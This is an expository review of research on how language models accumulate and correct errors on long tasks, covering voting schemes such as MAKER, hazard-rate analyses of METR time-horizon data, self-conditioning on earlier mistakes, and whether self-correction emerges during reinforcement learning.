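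*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) summarises von Neumann's result that a noisy circuit can imitate a perfect circuit of any size, with only a modest increase in the number of gates, if its gates fail less often than a threshold rate. Later researchers found the exact threshold for some kinds of circuit. *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) reports that Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller found it to be one in six for gates with three inputs.

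*Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) shows that if every gate fails at or above the threshold rate, some functions cannot be computed reliably, however the gates are arranged. This result covers formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. The proof that reliable computation is possible below the threshold requires gates to fail independently. Independence is a reasonable first assumption for electronic parts but a much riskier one for several copies of the same language model.

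Where a system corrects its errors matters as much as how often its parts fail. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* compares two ways of voting among several copies of a computation, either once at the end or after each part. In the earlier example of a 100-step task with 99% success on each step, a complete run was right 37% of the time. A majority of three complete runs would be right only 30% of the time. Taking a majority of three attempts at each step would instead complete the task without a mistake 97% of the time.

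### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied step-by-step voting to language models. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments by Shojaee and colleagues, the accuracy of models that wrote out the whole solution collapsed at around eight disks, or 255 moves.

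MAKER makes a separate call to a model for every move. Each call contains the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a simple strategy for choosing the next one. The model returns a move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. Because each call contains no history beyond the previous move, the model can't lose its place in a long text or be misled by its own earlier reasoning.

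For each move the system collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. It throws away any response that is too long or in the wrong format, since both tend to accompany confused reasoning. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

When p is above one half, (1 − p)/p is below 1, so a large enough k makes a wrong decision as unlikely as one wishes. When p is one half, the vote is a coin toss for any k. When p is below one half, a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. One half is therefore MAKER's version of von Neumann's threshold. The threshold is somewhat lower if the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer then only has to be more common than each of them.

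Raising the formula to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing the task without a mistake. The table shows the lead that the system needs for a 95% chance, and the average number of votes it would have to collect on each move of the longer puzzle:

| Chance of a right answer per vote | Lead for 1,023 moves | Lead for 1,048,575 moves | Votes per move for the longer puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
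| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 25 | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 248 | 421 | about 21,000 |

Making the puzzle a thousand times longer less than doubles the required lead, k, because k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Length alone is therefore barely an obstacle. But the computation required grows without limit as p approaches one half, so a model that had only just crossed the threshold would be useless in practice. As models improved, the computation needed for a long task would fall steadily from an impractical amount to a practical one.

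Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates on random samples of single moves. The rates barely changed as they added disks, and some small models did about as well as more expensive reasoning models. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which made errors on the order of one move in a thousand when its responses were short, and set k at 3. The system got every move right. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, so nearly all the cost came from those rounds.

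Shojaee and colleagues had also given their models a method for solving the puzzle, so the method alone can't explain the difference. MAKER added short, separate calls and a vote on every move. The system corrects a mistake when other votes outnumber it, without any model reviewing its own work. A system can therefore become reliable over very long tasks even if the model's intrinsic self-correction doesn't improve. This supports the existence of a threshold, but it is little evidence about whether a single model working alone will reach one.

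### Errors that every vote shares

The voting formula treats each vote as an independent draw with the same chance of being right at every step. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer at some step, more votes make that answer more likely to win. An average success rate of 99.9% could mean that the model fails occasionally on every step, which voting can correct, or that it almost always fails on one step in a thousand, which voting can't.

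Over a million steps, even very rare blind spots can make failure almost certain. If the most common answer is wrong at one step in 100,000, the 20-disk puzzle contains about ten such steps. If they occur at random, the chance of meeting none is about 0.003%. For a 95% chance of meeting none, such steps would have to be rarer than one in 20 million.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the model consistently got one move in 100,000 wrong, a sample of 10,000 would include no such moves about 90% of the time.

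The full run contained correlated errors. If errors were independent, at most one or two moves should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. Many more moves did when the system accepted long responses and tried to repair bad formatting. Discarding those responses reduced the number of such moves, which mattered more than the small drop in the average error rate.

Move 10,241 shows how close a vote can come to failing. The legal move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In published samples of the wrong answers, the model had read one stack upside down, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct answer needed 18 rounds of voting to win, while every other move needed far fewer. The vote-counting method also helped the correct answer somewhat. The two wrong candidates made the same illegal move but wrote the resulting stack differently,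 so the system counted their votes separately. If they had matched, their combined votes would have been harder to beat.

Asking a model to check its answers, rather than to vote, has the same problem. *SelfCheck* (2023) warned that a model's errors in checking are likely to correlate strongly with its errors in the original answer. To reduce this correlation, it had the model redo each step without seeing the first attempt and then compare the two. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. These measures can prevent repeated errors that come from a particular phrasing, but models that all share a false belief will still agree on the wrong answer.

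### Dividing the task

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The strategy in the prompt alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Each step is easy, looks much like the others and has one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues accept that the task tests execution but not insight, by which they mean working out the plan.

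Most long tasks don't come divided into steps, and some of their steps may be too hard for voting to help. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested models on 86 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.4-mini found the right answer at least once on 54.7% of the problems but picked it out on only 41.9%. On the 45.3% where all eight attempts were wrong, voting could not have produced the right answer. Splitting such a problem into easier steps might help, but someone or something would first have to work out what those steps are.

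In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models split the problems into parts as well as solve them. Some calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined the results. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in its test and 95% of the six-digit pairs. This shows that a person doesn't always have to split the problem, although multiplication has well-known methods and a single right answer.

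A software project has neither advantage. Two good designs may have almost no code in common, so a system that counts only identical answers would never reach a decision. It would need another model to judge whether two proposals are equivalent, and that model can also make mistakes. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* notes the corresponding weakness in hardware, where the circuit that takes the final majority has to be free of errors because no other circuit checks it.

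## The view that scale makes errors rarer without improving recovery

On the third view, larger models can complete longer tasks mostly because they make fewer mistakes, rather than because they recover from them better. The case for this view began with how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied survival analysis to METR's early time-horizon data. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machine parts last. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which here means the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far. (A minute means a minute of skilled human work, however fast the agent gets through it.)

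Ord proposed that each agent's hazard rate is roughly constant. An agent that has got an hour into a task is then as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first. The success rate declines exponentially with task length t, as radioactive atoms decay, and the agent's 50% time horizon T is its half-life:

success rate = 0.5^(t/T).

This is pⁿ, where n counts minutes of human work instead of steps, so an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a 16-hour task by splitting it in half. If it completes each half 50% of the time, it completes both only 25% of the time.

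Ord's model also predicts the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon, because three stretches of work, each with an 80% chance of success, have a combined chance of 51%. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes for the latter, which he considered close enough given the noise. At 99% reliability, the predicted horizon is about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or less than a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

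Ord found that the exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, even though it has one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part usually ruins the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would imply. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would give 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25% because he halved the success rate with each doubling of length, but his model requires squaring it, which makes the gap wider.) One explanation Ord offered was that people are better at correcting parts of a task that have gone wrong.

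### A chance of failure that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) re-analysed METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on. This is the Weibull model:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s is the task length at which the success rate has fallen to 37%, so a larger s stretches the curve to the right. The shape parameter κ sets how the hazard rate changes as the agent works. When κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rate rises if κ is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1, so that the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. At a κ of 0.6, each doubling of the time worked cuts the hazard rate by 24%.

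Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had a value of about 0.37. The difference matters most far from the 50% horizon, as the formula shows for three hypothetical workers who all have a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
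| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

The worker with the low human κ therefore does best on long tasks and worst on short ones. The human value also fits the result that puzzled Ord. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a κ of 0.37, the formula gives a 22% success rate on 12-hour tasks.

Hamilton's question came from cancer research. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of suppressing errors in their cells. He asked whether larger AI models had developed anything similar. More capable models had much lower hazard rates overall, but he found no link between κ and model size. He suggested that scaling makes errors rarer without making models steadier as a task goes on. He also warned against reading too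 much into the result, since weak models fail so early that their data provide little evidence about κ.

Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February. He was persuaded by finding that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number can always fit at least as well. He also noted that the κ values clustered around 0.6 and had changed little over the years, while the other parameter had improved a great deal.

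Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a human-like κ, which would explain its excellent 50% horizon and mediocre 80% horizon. With a κ of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and with a κ of 0.37 it is about one twenty-first. But when Hamilton added the model on 3 February, its κ was similar to those of other AI models. Its overall hazard level, like GPT-5's, had instead become similar to that of people. Ord was "pretty puzzled" and suspected noise, since there is little data on any single model.

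### Two curves that fit equally well

Hamilton's curve fits the data no better than METR's logistic curve. Each was the better fit for seven models, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the logistic curve. The logistic curve has no κ, and its slope β determines how far the 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains.

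The claim that hazard rates fall doesn't depend on choosing the Weibull curve. On tasks much longer than the 50% horizon, the logistic curve implies a hazard rate of roughly β/t, which also falls as t grows. But the two curves differ at high reliability, where Ord reports that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in principle, but concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons.

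Neither curve should be taken literally at that end. With the human κ and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the Weibull formula implies that skilled professionals reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second. A κ estimated mostly from moderately difficult tasks can fit those tasks well but fit easy ones very badly.

### Why a larger model might have the same κ

One explanation for an unchanging κ is the architecture of current models. At each step an agent reads the record of its work so far and generates the next action. Its parameters don't change during the task, so it can carry forward only text, and the important parts become harder to pick out as the text grows. A person who spends two weeks on a project learns which approaches fail and develops a feel for the problem, which makes mistakes less likely in the second week. A larger model makes fewer mistakes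 at each step, but it learns no more from the work than a smaller one does.

If that is right, further scaling will stretch the curve without changing its shape, and κ will improve only when models can learn during a task. That improvement would matter for long tasks. In the table above, changing κ from 0.6 to the human value raises success on a four-hour task from 20% to 31%, with no change in the 50% horizon.

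The argument rests on a small, noisy set of estimates, which could hide a link between κ and size. It also simplifies how agents work. Many can keep notes, search their earlier work or return to a saved version of a project, and any of these might lower κ without a new architecture. The newest models in Hamilton's analysis date from 2025, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones.

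### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A more basic problem with treating κ as a measure of recovery is that METR recorded whether each agent completed each task, not when it failed. The hazard rate therefore comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the overall hazard rate will appear to fall even if it is constant within every task.

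Suppose that half the tasks of any length have a hazard rate of 0.1 failures an hour and the other half a rate of 1. The agent never corrects anything:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Overall hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 3 hours | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 5 hours | 61% | 1% | 31% | 0.11 |

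The overall rate falls because attempts at hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly attempts at easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the overall success rates at one and three hours has a κ of about 0.65, within Hamilton's range for leading models. If the hard tasks had a rate of 2 instead of 1, κ would be about 0.38, almost the same as the human value. A wider spread of difficulty could therefore explain the whole difference between models and people.

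One reason to expect a wider spread in the human data is that each AI curve describes one model, whereas the human curve pools people with different skills. Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing people would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard rate, and added in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks would do the same for AI agents. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) develops this point, which has long been familiar in the study of human mortality, and argues that time-horizon curves cannot separate the two effects. It proposes running agents repeatedly on the same tasks instead.

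METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggest that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. If they were equally hard, the model should have succeeded on all six attempts or failed on all six in only about 3% to 7% of tasks near its 50% horizon. It did so in about two thirds of them.

Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changes between two and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Over that range, success hardly declines although the tasks become 15 times longer, so the hazard rate per minute appears to fall steeply, for reasons that need not involve recovery. METR's logistic curve has the same weakness. A commenter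 on the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* notes that any mismatch between human time and difficulty for AI affects the shape of the curve.

An experiment could help distinguish learning during a task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon and a κ of 0.6 completes four-hour tasks 20% of the time. If its hazard rate falls as it works, handing each hour to a fresh copy of the agent would remove that benefit, and success would drop to about 6%. If the curve only reflects a mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard rate, splitting them would make no difference, apart from anything lost in the handover.

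A large improvement in self-correction could also leave κ unchanged. If a model starts to repair half its mistakes promptly, its hazard rate halves throughout the task, so its horizons get longer but the shape of the curve stays the same. A falling hazard rate, in turn, doesn't require any improvement in self-correction. The third view may still be right, but it needs evidence from inside the task.

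### When models see their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, provided such evidence with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model only had to keep repeating a step it could already do, without needing outside knowledge or a plan.

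Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of the initial group, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. Larger models lasted many more turns, even when smaller ones had done equally well on the first, so size improved their execution of the task as well as their knowledge.

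Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately and found that accuracy declined as the task went on. The growing length of the conversation could itself have made the task harder. But the conversation also contained the model's earlier mistakes, and because language models are trained to continue text in a way that fits what came before, a conversation full of errors might lead the model to make more.

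To tell these explanations apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, small models still did worse than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so size largely solved the problem of length. When some of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning.

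This is much stronger evidence than the shape of a success curve because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. It shows that mistakes can cause more mistakes, which is how uncorrected errors multiply when repair is too slow. It also closely fits the third view, since larger models made fewer errors of their own but remained vulnerable to errors already in their context.

Sinha and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the test with versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. The training may have led the models to produce the right answer rather than a continuation that fits the preceding text. Another possible reason is that the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the record, and their new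 reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

In that case the models were avoiding the influence of old mistakes, which is different from finding and repairing them. The researchers note that their measure of task accuracy gives no credit for self-correction. When they told models to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary, Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows and their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and often made arithmetic errors while checking.

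Removing old turns from the record worked better. Models that were given only the most recent turns kept going for longer, as one would expect if old errors were hurting their performance. MAKER's short calls may have helped it for the same reason. Removing old turns suits a task like keeping a running total, where only the latest value matters, but not a project in which an early decision affects later ones.

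Thinking also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, even with 670 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, could add more than 100. At an accuracy of at least 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Majority voting among several answers helped only slightly.

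The task is artificial, so it can't show how common self-conditioning is in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues looked for it in records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks, and estimated that similar behaviour played a part in 20% to 48% of the failures. They admit that it is hard to judge objectively which steps were wrong. The experiments support the third view well for models that answer without reasoning, but much less for the reasoning models that developers now sell as their most capable. In reasoning models, training and thinking time fixed a weakness that increasing model size had not.

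### Errors that grow with depth

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that models face a limit that neither training nor longer reasoning easily removes. In their main test, a model must rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50.

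A constant chance of error at each step would not produce this pattern. Guo and colleagues propose that the chance of error grows in a straight line with the number of steps already taken. For GPT-4o, their fitted values are

error at step d = 0.02 + 0.001d.

The model errs about 3% of the time at step 10 and 7% at step 50. The chance of reaching depth d without an error is at most about exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²), which falls to 50% at a depth of about 22. If the error rate had stayed at 2%, the chance would have fallen to 50% at a depth of about 35. GPT-4o's scores at depths 10 and 30 correspond to a Weibull κ of about 1.3. The hazard rate rises here, whereas in METR's data it appears to fall.

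Across 12 models, success on the puzzles fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31. Increasing model size from 7 or 8 billion parameters to about 70 billion raised that depth only from 19 or 20 to 28. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 31, ahead of the larger o3 at 29, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the way o3-mini reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27. When Guo and colleagues gave the models a program that could solve the puzzles, success at depths above 20 rose from 17–42% to 76–94%.

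They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 perfect solutions, which improved its score by only 0.9 percentage points. They see this as a sign that the architecture limits performance. To generate each token, a model gives some earlier parts of the text more weight than others, a process called attention. They argue that as the text gets longer, the weight spreads more thinly and the model loses track of the current order of the items.

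The rise in errors is better established than this explanation. Attention did spread out as accuracy fell in the models that could be examined, but both change with depth, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. The paper estimates that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and the effect that would have to explain the rest was not measured. The training experiment involved one small model, and the relation between size and depth is based on only four models.

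Deeper puzzles are also harder, not just longer, because a model has to find the sequence of swaps as well as carry it out. Guo and colleagues estimated the error rates from scores on puzzles of different depths, without measuring how often a model went wrong at each step after a correct start. Some of the apparent rise could therefore come from harder puzzles, much as an apparent fall can come from a mixture of easy and hard ones. GPT-5's 2,176 additions also show that the limit of 19 to 31 steps doesn't apply to all long calculations, although GPT-5 was not among the 12 models.

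Rising error rates in these experiments are compatible with the falling hazard rate in METR's data. The hazard rate could rise within every METR task and still appear to fall overall if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. METR's agents can also run a program, see it fail and try again, which gives them chances to recover that a model adding numbers from memory doesn't have.

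## Whether self-correction appears suddenly during training

Reinforcement learning stopped some models from copying their own earlier mistakes, which making models larger had not done. The abilities behind self-correction might therefore appear at a particular point in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known claim that they do.

### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (one that has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in answering questions). DeepSeek used only reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct final answers and for following a set format, and showed it no examples of how to check its work. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

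During training, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek presents this as a model learning to rethink. As an example of self-correction it is weak. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, the model then begins the same squaring again, and the excerpt ends before the answer. (The excerpt omits some lines, which may contain a mistake.)

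DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but". Their combined count rose gradually to five to seven times its starting level. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek called this sudden increase in "wait" the aha moment.

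At step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. It attributes a jump in both performance and answer length to this change, but doesn't connect the change to the spike in "wait". Longer answers could also explain the gradual rise in the other reflective words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's answers to MATH questions were about eight times as long as the base model's. If DeepSeek's figures are raw counts, reflective words may not have become more common relative to the length of the answers.

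### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions and found that some of its answers already contained reflection. One answer included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." They searched the answers for 15 phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", and counted a match only if GPT-4o-mini also judged that the answer contained reflection. They left "wait" off the list because it too often appeared in answers without reflection.

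R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened an existing behaviour. Liu and colleagues also argue that the training algorithm can make answers longer for reasons unrelated to reflection. The version they analysed divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token in a 4,000-token wrong answer receives a quarter of the penalty it would in a 1,000-token one. This favours long wrong answers. When they removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

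A model can also correct itself without the telltale words. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to replicate DeepSeek's training in which the model showed complex self-correction but never announced an aha moment. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that began with base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs the word stayed almost absent. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (The low starting score partly reflects a prompt format that suited the base model badly.)

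Where "wait" did become common, it usually came from the training data. The open model OLMo-3 wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its initial training and 4.03 times after the next stage, when its developers added examples of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. A chart of OLMo-3's training would show "wait" appearing abruptly because the data changed. Kou and colleagues studied models of up to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than R1-Zero, so they haven't explained DeepSeek's spike. Still, their results make the frequency of "wait" a poor measure of when a model learns to correct itself.

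### Whether second thoughts help

A better test is whether reconsidering leads to right answers, and whether it starts to do so at some point in training. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. They saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, at successive points in training and collected more than a million answers to mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They used GPT-4o to identify the answers in which a model changed strategy partway through.

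Changes of strategy occurred in 6.31% of answers and did not become more common with training. On mathematics, the smallest model was right 14% of the time when it changed strategy and 33% when it didn't. Comparing answers to the same problem reduced the gap to about eight percentage points. Changes of strategy did not become reliably helpful at any stage of training.

However, a model may change strategy because it is already struggling with the problem, in which case the change may do no harm. The training also raised the three models' mathematics scores by only four to eight points, so it may have ended before any sudden improvement could occur. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce an aha moment, but it can't rule one out in a much larger run.

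d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also prompted the smallest model to reconsider its answers, which raised its mathematics score by 8.4 points. From their counts, its ECR and EIR were both about 23%, so by the break-even rule it gained only because two thirds of its answers were wrong to begin with.

Liu and colleagues also found mixed results with R1-Zero. They took questions on which it sometimes reflected and sampled 100 answers to each. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Here too, the model may have reflected mainly when it was struggling.

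Kou and colleagues got around this problem by inserting the mistakes themselves. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with an added arithmetic error, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an inserted error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |

The model became better at telling flawed work from sound work, although it also raised more false alarms. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can improve error detection, and much better evidence than a word count. It doesn't show how often the model then corrected the errors it found, and it covers only arithmetic mistakes in one training run.

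Kou and colleagues also found that an AI judge can get the trend in revisions backwards. Experts labelled 60 sentences written before and after OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, and their labels implied that revisions had risen from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences. One AI judge's labels for the same sentences implied a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's labels implied a rise. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found high agreement between GPT-4o's labels and human ones, but the judge that got the trend backwards had also agreed reasonably well with the experts on individual sentences.

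### Habits that training can build on

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked at why the same training helps one model much more than another. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for Llama.

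Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from failed attempts much more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits made the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples of them written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. It did equally well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, as long as they showed these habits. When the examples contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at roughly 30% to 35%.

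Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if it appears in some successful attempts, so a model that never backtracks can't be rewarded for backtracking. Whether self-correction seems to emerge in a training run may therefore depend mostly on what the model could do before the run.

This is mixed evidence for the view that scale does not improve recovery. Before any of this training, Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the useful habits than the 3B model but still did little backtracking. Size alone had therefore not produced backtracking, the habit most relevant to recovery, but a set of examples produced it in the 3B model. Countdown is an easy setting for backtracking, though, because a player can check any attempt by comparing the result with the target.

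Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. Someone counting reflective phrases might have concluded that the model was checking its answers less, even though it was still searching and rejecting wrong answers.

### How a smooth law can look sudden

Qwen's improvement around step 30 need not have involved a sudden change in how the model learned. Suppose that a model uses some method successfully with probability p, and that training strengthens the method in proportion to how often it succeeds. A simple rule with this property is

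rate of increase in p = r·p(1 − p),

where r sets the speed of learning. The factor p keeps growth slow while successes are rare, and the factor 1 − p slows it again when few failures remain. The result is a logistic curve, and the time it takes to rise from p₁ to p₂ is

[ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))] / r.

The table shows how much the starting point matters:

| Success rate at the start | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
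|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11.6/r | 4.4/r |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7/r | 4.4/r |
| 1 in 100 | 2.4/r | 4.4/r |

A model that starts with a success rate of one in a million takes more than twice as long to reach 10% as to go from 10% to 90%. For more than half of the time before it reaches 10%, its success rate is below one in a thousand, so a test with a few hundred questions would usually record no successes. A chart would show a long flat line and then a rapid rise, even though the rule never changed. All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for many apparent jumps, does not cause this rise.

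Two models can also look fundamentally different when only their starting success rates differ. At time 10/r, a model that started at one in a thousand has reached 96%, while one that started at one in a million has reached only 2%. If training stopped there, the second model would seem unable to learn the method. Gandhi and colleagues may have seen something like this with Qwen and Llama, although they did not fit this curve to their results.

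The rule is an illustration, and real training may follow a different one. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, where a model makes a single choice between a right and a wrong option, p grows at a rate of r·p²(1 − p)². Starting from one in a million, p would take about 1,000,000/r to reach 10% and then another 27/r to reach 90%. The flat stretch is much longer because successes are rare and each one has less effect on the model.

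Luck also matters when successes are this rare. With 512 answers per step, as in R1-Zero's training, a run of 1,000 steps produces 512,000 answers. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of using the method successfully, only about 40% of runs would contain even one success to reinforce. Runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, could then diverge, with some improving suddenly and others staying flat. Averaging these runs could produce a gradual curve that resembles none of them, so a study that reports only the average can miss sudden changes.

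### Thresholds on other measures

The strongest evidence of a threshold would appear on several kinds of measure, including ones that give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss in predicting the next token instead of by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. This threshold did not depend on the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, or whether the score was continuous. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists the tasks as GSM8K, a Chinese version of it, and two broad exams of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and C-Eval.

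If L is the loss, η the threshold and zero the score for guessing, then

performance = f(L) when L is below η, and 0 otherwise,

where f rises as the loss falls. The loss in turn depends on the number of parameters N:

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α.

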